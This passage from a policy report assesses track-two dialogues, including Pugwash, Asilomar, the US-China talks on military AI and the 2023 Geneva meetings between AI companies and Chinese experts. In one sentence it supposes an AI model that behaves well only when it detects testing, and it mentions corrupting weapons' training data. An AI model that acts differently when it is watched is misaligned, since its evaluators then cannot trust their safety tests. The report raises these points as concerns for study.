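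Senator Thomas Dodd made the most damaging attack. In 1961 his Internal Security Subcommittee published a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves" and portrayed the Americans as unwitting tools of Soviet propaganda. According to Rubinson, its only evidence was favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. The report did little harm at first, because President Kennedy, who had just taken office, valued scientists' advice and sent greetings to the conferences.

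Lyndon Johnson sent Pugwash greetings only once, in early 1964. That September, two well-connected Americans at a Pugwash conference in Czechoslovakia cabled the White House to ask for another message. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of repeated official blessings. In a franker note to Bundy, the State Department said that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson found little evidence that anyone in Congress was about to attack Johnson over it. But Johnson, who knew Dodd well, once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. He also disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists, many of whom opposed the war in Vietnam, so fear of Dodd was probably only part of the explanation.

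The conferences' public statements made matters worse. At the 1964 meeting, the organising committee announced that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, called the result a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bernard Feld, the physicist who by then led the American group, thought this was unfair, and argued that serious talks with influential scientists were worth a small propaganda advantage for the Soviets.

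It is harder to say how much Pugwash harmed its participants, because several were already in political trouble. Michel Magat, a French scientist, missed a 1958 conference on radiation in Vermont because his American visa came too late. He blamed his earlier "pacifist activities" and warned Rabinowitch that others might be unable to attend Pugwash meetings in the United States. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped plan the first conference, stepped back for fear of damaging its reputation. In 1960 Ford Foundation representatives told the American group that it would have to replace Rabinowitch with someone more "reliable" to get a grant. The group kept him and got the money, though Ford later spent its funds elsewhere.

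Scientists were divided over Pugwash. In a survey Rotblat conducted in about 1959, 48 per cent of the British scientists who replied favoured it, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent. Some did not want to be involved in anything political.

Pugwash was also accused of anti-communism and of links to the CIA. In 1966 Eaton complained that an "aggressively anti-communist" faction, some of it linked to the agency, was gaining control of the conferences. A year later the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding student, academic and cultural organisations. Feld assured his colleagues that Pugwash was not among them, joking that the agency "clearly thought us either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support". The chemist Linus Pauling claimed without evidence that the CIA had given Pugwash $100,000. Rubinson found that the American leaders worried more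 about being linked to the CIA than about being called communist, and they began to check that the people they proposed had no CIA connections. According to Guest and colleagues, who cite Gordon Barrett's research on Chinese scientists and Pugwash, some groups avoided Pugwash's ideas because they thought it too friendly to communism and others because they thought it too hostile.

### What Pugwash added to the test ban

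Historians often credit Pugwash with helping bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all nuclear tests except those underground. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

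The Soviet government proposed a pause in nuclear testing in June 1957, a month before the first Pugwash conference, so the idea of a test ban did not come from Pugwash. By the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet government experts were working on the technical problems in Geneva. The Pugwash scientists discussed the ban at nine of their first eleven conferences and spent much of that time on how to detect cheating. But the 1963 treaty avoided the old argument over inspectors on Soviet territory by leaving underground tests legal.

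The best evidence that Pugwash had influence comes from Jerome Wiesner, an American scientist who had advised Eisenhower. After the Lac Beauport conference, he told the president and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger the United States, though he could have reached that judgement without meeting any Russians. His report from the 1960 conference in Moscow is stronger evidence, because he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. He became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and in a 1987 letter he said that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me" in the effort to achieve a ban.

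Pugwash's influence can therefore be traced through a named person who held high office and acknowledged the connection, which is not possible for most dialogues. Yet the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than a year after Wiesner's encouraging report. At the Senate's hearings on the treaty, conservative senators said that the Soviet scientists had lied to him in Moscow. The scientists may not have known their government's plans, but either way their information was a poor guide to what the government did next.

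Other explanations for the treaty are at least as strong. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. From that month until the treaty's signing, Norman Cousins, an American with no official position, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the treaty in the Senate, he said it was "not standing upon the foundation of trust", which Pugwash had hoped to build. The conferences probably gave one important adviser a better understanding of Soviet thinking and more confidence that a deal was possible. Nothing in this record shows that the treaty would have come later, or looked different, without them.

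Kraft and Sachse would rather not judge Pugwash by such a narrow test, and suggest that its long life is a good measure of its usefulness. The organisation also shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995. But its survival shows only that enough people found the meetings worth attending. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse conceded in an earlier collection, *Scientists, Transnational Networks, and the Complexity of Nuclear Histories* (2018), that historians know "remarkably little" about the impact of such groups.

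### Distrusted in public, useful in private

In 1965 the British Foreign Office learned that the State Department sent no official representative to Pugwash, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting". But the department did "discreetly" brief the Americans who went. At the time, Thompson was complaining about Soviet propaganda and the White House was refusing to send greetings.

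The two attitudes were compatible because a private briefing carried almost no risk, while a public greeting could hurt the president politically. Congress and the voters would have taken a greeting as a sign that he approved of Pugwash, and an opponent like Dodd could have quoted it. A briefing might also produce information about Soviet thinking. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told Feld that the conferences were most useful as "informal sounding boards" for ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not yet adopted. From about 1960, people close to Western governments, including Henry Kissinger and the British defence scientist Solly Zuckerman, attended some of the conferences.

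Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who took part, wrote that the Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, but he saw their closeness to it as an advantage because what he said to them could reach Soviet policymakers quickly.

Pugwash's usefulness depended on a shortage of other channels. As official talks on arms control multiplied in the later 1960s, governments needed it less, and Feld recalled in 1981 that it had come to seem "less and less interesting". Its usefulness also brought pressure from American officials, who hinted that they would think better of the conferences if the American participants restrained their Soviet colleagues' statements. The American group never agreed, and Rubinson thinks it gave up political influence to keep its independence. Southeast Asian institutes later faced the same autonomy dilemma and chose influence over independence.

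### Asilomar and the reporters

The biologists who met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, had a more limited problem. They had learned to insert genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. The previous year Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues had asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The biologists met to decide how the work could safely resume.

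The Asilomar conference brought together invited experts, nearly all of them scientists, and much of the discussion was technical. Participants considered, for example, how to create modified organisms that could not live outside a laboratory. According to a 2015 case study by Katja Grace, which Guest and colleagues draw on, the main organiser, Berg, thought such problems kept the scientists interested in the whole conference.

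Unlike the organisers of Pugwash, Berg wanted journalists in the room. He believed their presence made the recommendations more legitimate, because the conference would otherwise have looked like "a secretive meeting of scientists" handing down rules for everyone else. Reporters could tell the public what the risks were, who disagreed and why the majority had decided as it did. If the organisers had written a summary instead, readers would have had to take their word for it.

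Openness was less risky at Asilomar than it would have been at Pugwash, where a Soviet physicist who departed from his instructions could expect much worse than the embarrassment a biologist might feel after changing her mind in front of a reporter. Guest and colleagues generally favour confidentiality, but they suggest that organisers consider Berg's open approach when a dialogue needs wide public acceptance.

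The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most American medical research, adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement, and similar bodies in other countries did the same. This is much clearer evidence of influence than there is for Pugwash's effect on the test ban, because the scientists put their proposals in writing and an agency with the power to act on them did so. A university laboratory that ignored the NIH's rules could lose its grants.

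Critics objected that the scientists were regulating themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to stop the experiments and then to resume them, and so were making public policy in private. The presence of reporters did not resolve this objection, because they could describe the decision but had no part in it. The people who lived near the laboratories had no part in it either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents examined them.

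In the scientists' defence, they had raised the alarm themselves and delayed their own research, and few other people then understood the risks well enough to write sensible rules. These are good reasons for letting them speak first, but weaker reasons for letting them decide how much risk their neighbours should bear.

### When companies hold the knowledge

Participants in Berg's conference could discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA in detail because many of them did the experiments. They worked mostly in universities and expected to publish their results. Companies now hold most of the knowledge about the most advanced AI systems and decide what their employees may say about it. A dialogue among professors may therefore lack the facts it needs, and company engineers who are invited may not be allowed to share them.

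Some of this secrecy is reasonable because, as Guest and colleagues point out, research on making AI safe is closely tied to research on making it more capable. An engineer who explains how her company controls a model may have to explain how it built the model. Biologists at Asilomar had much less reason to worry that discussing containment frankly would give away something valuable.

The way Asilomar's recommendations became binding is also hard to copy. An agency that funded much of the research turned them into rules, but AI companies largely fund their own research. If a dialogue recommends a limit on what they build, either a government has to impose it by law or the companies have to accept it voluntarily. If the companies regulate themselves, Kennedy's objection would be stronger than it was in 1975, because they would have far more money at stake than the biologists did.

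Pugwash is a closer parallel in the unequal position of its participants. Guest and colleagues compare the Soviet scientists' ties to their government with those of Chinese AI researchers today, citing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy receives money from the central and city governments and was a leading developer of advanced models when they wrote in 2023. The Soviet record suggests that a participant who keeps to a script may still be able to take a proposal to the country's leaders. But Topchiev could do so because he was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the party trusted him. A Chinese professor under equally strict control may not have that access.

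The test ban may be a misleading precedent. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, so three governments that distrusted one another could sign the treaty without allowing inspectors in. No one can tell from another continent what an AI model is learning to do inside a company's data centre.

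## The US-China dialogues on military AI

The US-China talks on military AI are the closest modern equivalent of Pugwash. Experts from the two rival powers, many of whom have worked for their governments, discuss weapons in private, and some now claim part of the credit for a statement by the two countries' presidents. The talks have run in at least two series. Brookings runs the better documented one with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University.

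### Fourteen rounds with Tsinghua

Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue when he worked at Brookings. In the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams, he recalled that people in Beijing and Washington were already talking about an AI arms race in 2018. AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many of them that AI was improving very fast. Yet the two countries had hardly any way to discuss its military uses. Meserole also thought that the rules restraining nuclear weapons had begun as understandings between two superpowers and spread from there, so he wanted to start with two countries instead of the whole world.

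In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, remembers that people from Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the chairperson of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and proposed a dialogue. The first round took place in Beijing that October.

Two private bodies funded the dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. The teams met in Munich in February 2020, then online during the pandemic. Brookings says the later meetings took place in neutral countries, but the teams have returned to Munich, in a NATO country, where many officials and experts gather each February for a security conference. The teams had held eleven rounds by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence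 in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Chinese team, puts the total at fourteen by June 2026.

Fu led the Chinese side at first, and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the Americans. Colin Kahl took over the American team after serving as the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden. The Chinese team draws on a pool of twenty to thirty experts, who also meet among themselves. Not all of them attend each round, but the core of both teams has stayed much the same, so participants were still dealing with people they knew when relations between their governments got worse.

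The two teams said nothing in public for the first fourteen months. Fu and Allen (2020) then each published an essay in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Both teams had agreed that armies should use AI weapons in keeping with international law, that people should exercise appropriate oversight or control over them, and that the talks should continue. These are cautious points, and the first restates obligations that both countries already had. The essays reveal more about the questions the teams discussed but didn't settle. The teams had asked whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt the data that train each other's systems, which could lead a weapon to mistake civilians for soldiers. The Chinese team had proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

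Meserole thinks the most useful early exercise was having each team write memos, before the first rounds, on how it thought AI systems could fail. Some people in both countries were arguing that the other side did not understand these failures and would rush its weapons into service, so caution was too risky for their own side. The memos gave participants written evidence against that argument. Meserole did not say whether anyone in a defence ministry read them.

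Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios to get participants away from their prepared remarks. She wrote the accident in each scenario so that either country could have caused it. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side of a game and had them deal with an AI system's mistake during a conventional war. The two teams took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found the choices informative because each team picked the dangers that worried it most.

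The participants still differed over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who studies cybersecurity, said he did not believe current methods would lead to it. The Americans took the prospect more seriously. Xiao said Chinese scientists were themselves fiercely divided over it. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe they had such a system, because they might then let it make decisions about war.

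Xiao believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building trust among the experts. She also admits that bad relations limited its progress and that each new round of American sanctions made the meetings harder.

### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things. Xiao says they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The AI teams decided instead to write two parallel glossaries, one by each side.

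The American glossary, published by the Brookings Institution (2024), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Another country might reserve the term for weapons that nobody can call back. If the two countries then promised to limit "autonomous weapons", one would be promising far more than the other, and each might later accuse the other of cheating. A single compromise definition would have hidden this problem, and it would have had little force because the participants cannot change the definitions their armed forces use.

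The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from spring 2024, describes how the work began. At their ninth round, in Munich that February, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published for six terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the terminology group, said the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently, as well as to agree on definitions. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", for example, it was also learning how each country's technical traditions and ideas about security shape its fears about AI.

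Brookings published the first American terms on 30 August 2024. It added nine in March 2025, including "loss of control" and "strategic stability", and one more, "dual-use technology", in January 2026. Tsinghua has published Chinese counterparts. The later terms move from weapons towards general dangers, and some of the definitions are unusual. The American definition of "existential risk" covers any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population or make half of the world's infrastructure immediately unusable, whereas many writers use the term for threats of human extinction or something comparably final.

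The American team emphasised that none of its definitions is official, but Forrest called the result a "common glossary". Xu (2025) called it "shared" in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*. The American and Chinese experts had set out to record where they differ on what the words mean, but a reader of either description could easily conclude that they had agreed.

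### The meetings that led to Thailand

In May 2024 a second group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand. The main public account, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, is based on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and with a former senior American official who would not be named. Both asked the reporter not to publish until the meeting was over.

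The article does not name the organiser, but the work it describes closely matches documents from two organisations in Geneva, so both were probably involved. One is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private body that mediates in conflicts. The other is INHR, a non-governmental organisation founded by Eric Richardson, a former American diplomat who worked in and on China, according to a speaker's biography from University College Cork.

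The Americans at these meetings had closer contact with the Pentagon than anyone has reported for the Brookings dialogue. Before leaving for Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and new technology, and it was due to report back. The anonymous official also described a looser arrangement, in which former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The official could only hope that the Chinese did something similar.

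When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They had the same trouble with terminology as the Brookings teams, and made progress only after both sides had put their definitions in writing. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue published a non-binding draft code from two years of such consultations, which also included Europeans and Latin Americans. The centre wanted to find out whether experts could agree on limits in private before AI weapons became too common to limit in practice.

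The former official thought the Chinese had come to talk about broad principles. The Americans used role-play to argue for more detail. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", kills a pilot from the other. The government that owns the weapon explains that an algorithm went wrong and that nobody meant to shoot. The participants soon saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe this, even if it was true. A government would need records of how it had tested the weapon, and the other side would need some reason to trust them.

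The next subject was testing. The former official also recalled a "pretty contentious" exchange about acceptable error rates, in which a Chinese official said that a weapon should be 75 per cent safe. The Americans could not believe that he would accept a one-in-four risk of an accident. He answered, "What's the cost of that? One dead American?" The former official acknowledged that the Chinese official may have been joking. If a serving official made the remark, at least one meeting in the series was closer to track 1.5 than to track two, but the former official may have been using the word "official" loosely.

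In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of work. INHR published it, and *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists its 22 recommendations. For example, militaries should test a system in conditions as close as possible to real operations, and test it again before using it somewhere new. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, an unsigned text with the same 22 points at greater length, recommends that they keep the errors of generative AI in weapons and critical decisions within "negligible limits". It gives no percentage but requires each military to specify those limits and test against them. If this text came from the group that met in Thailand, the participants resolved their disagreement by agreeing on that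 wording and letting governments set the number.

They made more headway on accidents. The former official doubted that either China or the United States would ever let the other's investigators examine a crash. The longer text therefore recommends that governments decide in advance which incidents deserve an investigation, whether it may go beyond the country's own jurisdiction, and how to protect classified information while explaining what went wrong. Ruhl calls this sort of preparatory work a diplomatic subsidy. A diplomat who wanted an agreement on accidents could already start from it, but there is no sign yet that one has.

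The group planned to discuss AI and chemical or biological weapons next. INHR (2025) presented recommendations on AI and biology at the UN in Geneva in December 2025, with speakers from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an Indian military institute.

Neither American was naive about the meetings. The former official assumed that someone at each one was assigned to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because reports through Chinese intelligence would get their arguments to Beijing faster. That attitude is reasonable for messages participants want to send, but it does not address the risk that they will reveal technical knowledge by accident.

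### The official talks in Geneva

At about the same time as the Thailand meeting, on 14 May 2024, the two governments held their first official talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November at Woodside, California. The anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of that summit without track-two dialogues, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This may be partly right, but ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI by 2023, and Biden had signed a broad executive order on it shortly before the summit. His officials therefore already knew that AI mattered without hearing it from track-two participants.

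The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had kept quiet partly to "help lay a path" for the governments to deal with each other directly, according to the Brookings commentary. Weeks before the Geneva talks, Brookings also suggested that the governments discuss how to prevent AI weapons from escalating a conflict by accident, how to keep AI-assisted hackers away from hospitals and dams, and what to do if a faked video from one country began to circulate in the other.

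The meeting itself was disappointing. It produced no decisions and no joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted, although both governments expressed satisfaction. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, and the American co-chair was Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new technology, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Yang's job was relations with the United States and Center's was technology, which may indicate how differently the governments saw the meeting. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to the technology, Keaten and Chan reported for the Associated Press in *In first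 AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The delegations also discussed safety and risk.

Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the track-two dialogue, blames poor preparation. He told the Brookings podcast that the two sides arrived with different ideas of what was on the agenda and what they might achieve. By then, the dialogue's members had spent more than four years learning what each side meant and wanted, and had published a list of subjects. Either that knowledge had not reached the right people, or they had other priorities. The failure counts against the claim that track two had prepared the two governments for official talks, but it does not prove that the dialogue was useless, since officials can prepare badly whatever outsiders do for them.

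When the US and Chinese defence ministers met in Singapore a few weeks later, they did not discuss military AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust*.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. The agreement is the most important result anyone has claimed for track-two talks on AI.

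The participants had long been worried about this. In December 2020, Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which helped fund the dialogue, named nuclear command as a particular concern in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Schneider says that her first set of scenarios included the use of AI with nuclear weapons, and that both teams were willing to discuss it. But human control over nuclear use was not one of the three points that Fu and Allen announced in 2020. The Brookings commentary of spring 2024 was the first to publicly present it as something the teams agreed on. They must have reached agreement between those dates, unless they had done so earlier without making it public.

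The US government had meanwhile adopted the idea independently, as two former officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, described in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*. In 2021 a national commission on AI, where McGuire had been on the staff, recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. McGuire moved to the White House and in the middle of that year suggested that the United States adopt such a policy. He remembers people from the Defense Department finding the idea "weird". The Pentagon still included it in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, and Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, says the United States then tried for a couple of years to get China to make one too.

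The three texts are worth comparing:

- The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised a "human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.
- The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, by spring 2024, agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the "final decision" on using nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it.
- Biden and Xi, in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

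The presidents' sentence is closer to the experts' than to the Pentagon's. Like the experts' version, it omits the word "informing", which matters because an AI system with no role in launching weapons could still wrongly tell a president that enemy missiles will land in fifteen minutes. American policy also requires human involvement in informing the president, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. The resemblance is only slight evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement, because negotiators who wanted China to accept a long American sentence would probably have shortened it in a similar way without help.

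Claims about what the dialogue contributed vary in strength. Kahl made the mildest at the webinar in January 2025, when he said that the teams had agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. That is true, but it implies a larger contribution than he claimed. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and credits five years of the dialogue with laying the "groundwork" for the decision. The Geraldton Guardian's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, a newspaper report from Forrest's home state, says the talks "resulted in" the agreement. Shanahan made the strongest claim when he told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" between unofficial experts on the subject. He did not specify which dialogue he meant. He had taken part in the meetings that led to Thailand,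 where AI and nuclear command also came up, so Brookings and Shanahan may be crediting different groups with the same result.

These claims can be tested with four checks: dates, carriers, acknowledgement and rival explanations. The dates rule out the strongest claim, that the American position on human control came from the dialogue. The United States had a public policy on human control by 2022, at least a year before the teams are known to have agreed on anything similar. The American position may even have influenced the dialogue. Kahl was still the Pentagon's top policy official when the review appeared, and he would have brought the government's position with him when he led the American team after leaving office.

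In China's case, by contrast, the teams had agreed on the principle at least several months before Xi did, so if the dialogue had an effect, it was probably in Beijing.

The idea could have reached Xi's advisers in several ways. Fu had been a vice minister and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, so she would have known whom to call. Chinese scholars commonly write reports after meeting American experts, and officials could also have read the Brookings commentary. But no participant has named the person who took the idea to Xi's advisers, or described a meeting at which it changed somebody's mind, as Wiesner did for the test ban.

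Official acknowledgement is also missing. When a reporter asked how China's position had changed, Sullivan replied that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the journalists "to fill in the gaps". He added that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, had a good opportunity to claim credit in the 2026 collection, but he went straight from the Geneva talks to the Lima statement. He described track two as a "supplementary channel" that can build agreement among experts and eventually support official talks. Kahl and Shanahan had held high office, but they spoke as participants, and neither was in government when Biden met Xi in Lima.

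The main rival explanation is the direct diplomacy that Vaddi describes. He and McGuire were the officials involved, so they have reason to credit officials with the result. Still, their account includes dates, a document and a continuous effort by people whose job was to get the statement. China also seemed open to the idea early. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that by November 2023, before the Woodside summit, experts were saying nuclear command could be a key point of agreement.

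Another piece of evidence suggests that the diplomats deserve more credit than the unofficial talks. The reporter who questioned Sullivan said that a month or two before Lima, China had refused to sign an international text from Seoul that would have kept AI out of nuclear launches. China may have disliked other parts of that text, but if years of unofficial talks had already persuaded Beijing to endorse the principle, its refusal in September is hard to explain. Something about the November meeting between the two presidents, one of them about to leave office, made the principle acceptable to China.

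The statement also required little of either government. Sullivan did not think anyone was about to give a computer control of nuclear weapons, and neither president had to change any weapons or accept inspections. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, only "the same sentence on two readouts". Because so little was required, it is easier to believe that a modest push from experts could have helped, but also that China would have agreed without one.

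Shanahan's "only possible" is therefore too strong. The talks probably made the idea more familiar to some Chinese officials and gave them reason to think the American concern was sincere. "Groundwork" is a fair word for that, if it means one contribution among several. Nobody has shown that the statement would have come later without the talks.

### When officials supply the idea

Sarah Beran's account is better evidence, although it gives the experts less credit. She describes how American officials used track-two meetings to help restart military talks, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The officials tried out ideas at these meetings, including how senior the officers in the talks should be and what they should discuss, and formal negotiations followed. By the time of the Lima meeting, regular defence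 policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and contacts between regional commanders had all resumed.

In this case, the official who was in charge of China policy at the White House says openly that her government used the meetings. No similar statement supports Shanahan's claim. The order of events is also clear. But the proposals came from the government, and the experts conveyed them. The meetings may have saved time by showing which version China would accept, even if the talks would have resumed anyway.

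The nuclear statement could have a similar history. American officials had a policy in 2022 and wanted China to match it. Some of their former colleagues were on the American team in the unofficial talks, which covered the same subject. The officials may well have asked them how the Chinese participants reacted to a sentence about human control. No one has said this happened. If it did, the participants would be right that they had helped, though the idea was not theirs.

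### Edelman's reply to the sceptics

Hass has heard doubts about track two both inside government and since leaving it, and on the Brookings podcast in July 2026 he asked R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, how he would answer the cynics. Edelman said the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than the mutual trust that organisers often cite, because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. Neither wants AI to help terrorists with a biological weapon, and neither wants a machine's mistake to start a war. Americans and Soviets talked during the Cold War for the same kind of reason.

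Shared interests are a better foundation for these dialogues than trust among a few dozen people. This fits Kaye's view that adversaries can cooperate without liking each other. However, the interests that bring people to a meeting do not always hold outside it. Both countries want to avoid an accidental war, but each also wants better weapons than the other, and careful testing can delay those weapons.

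Edelman's second point was deniability. He compared track two with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity in which he had worked for years. Its members tried to work out where policy was heading and write down some common understandings, which governments could then adopt in part or walk away from. Deniability also helps explain why the evidence on the nuclear statement is so thin. A government that wants to be able to disown a conversation is unlikely to announce later that the conversation changed its mind, though the evidence would be just as thin if the conversation had changed nothing.

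He also argued that outsiders have time to think, which officials lack. The glossaries and the work on accident investigations show what people can do with that time, and they are useful whether or not the participants influenced the Lima statement. But they are slow to produce, and AI models improved enormously in the seventeen months between the first American terms and the latest.

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a track-two dialogue himself, told NPR that such talks can buy time and prepare for official contact, but "don't fill that vacuum" when leaders fail to lead. Events after the Geneva talks support his view. The experts had subjects ready for a second official meeting on AI, but the Biden administration never held one.

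Hass has come to expect uneven progress. He said some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. This pattern is familiar from long negotiations, but a funder should be careful with it, because any number of unproductive meetings can be excused as the wait before the next good one.

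## The Geneva talks between AI companies and Chinese experts

Most participants in the military dialogues understood how governments think about AI, but few had any influence over how it is built. In 2023 a private mediator instead brought together Chinese experts and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. They met in Geneva in July and October, months before the US and Chinese governments held separate official talks there. The meetings became public when the Financial Times reported them on 11 January 2024.

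### Who came and who knew

The Shaikh Group, which mostly mediates conflicts in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Scientists and policy specialists from the three companies met representatives of Tsinghua University and other institutions backed by the Chinese state. They discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need to invest more in safety research. Participants told the newspaper that they hoped to find a scientific way to build more advanced AI safely.

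Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* noted that China's big AI companies, such as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI. Neither report gives a reason. IAPS knew of relatively few leaders of Chinese AI companies who had spoken about the dangers of advanced AI, so the Chinese companies may have been less interested.

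Their absence made the two delegations unequal. The Western side included people who worked for the makers of leading models, while the Chinese side came from institutions close to the state. Those institutions may have had a route to officials, but they could not promise that Baidu would run a safety test. If the meetings had produced a good idea, it would probably have reached Western companies and Chinese ministries.

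All the reports of what governments knew rely on one anonymous negotiator. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) described this as "support" from all three governments. The difference matters for the talks' standing, because an official who hears about a meeting and does not object has consented only in a weak sense, and the evidence shows no more than that.

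### What a company employee can promise

A company employee can promise little at a dialogue, but she can act on what she hears. If a Tsinghua researcher showed that a common safety test misses models that behave well only when they detect that they are being tested, an engineer at an AI company might add a better test to the company's routine within weeks. A professor who heard the same presentation could publish a paper about it, but would have to rely on someone at a company to read it.

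This advantage has grown as AI development has moved into companies. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation. The paper describes the resulting problem as a gap between authority, which governments have, and capability, which a few firms have.

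Employees have less power to meet more demanding requests. An engineer can probably add a test, but only an executive can delay a release, and even an executive cannot safely agree with competitors to delay together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in 2026 that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

A government can also overrule a company. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an article in *China Daily*, complains that in June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. If Anthropic had promised a Chinese participant access to those models, it could not have kept that promise without Washington's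 consent.

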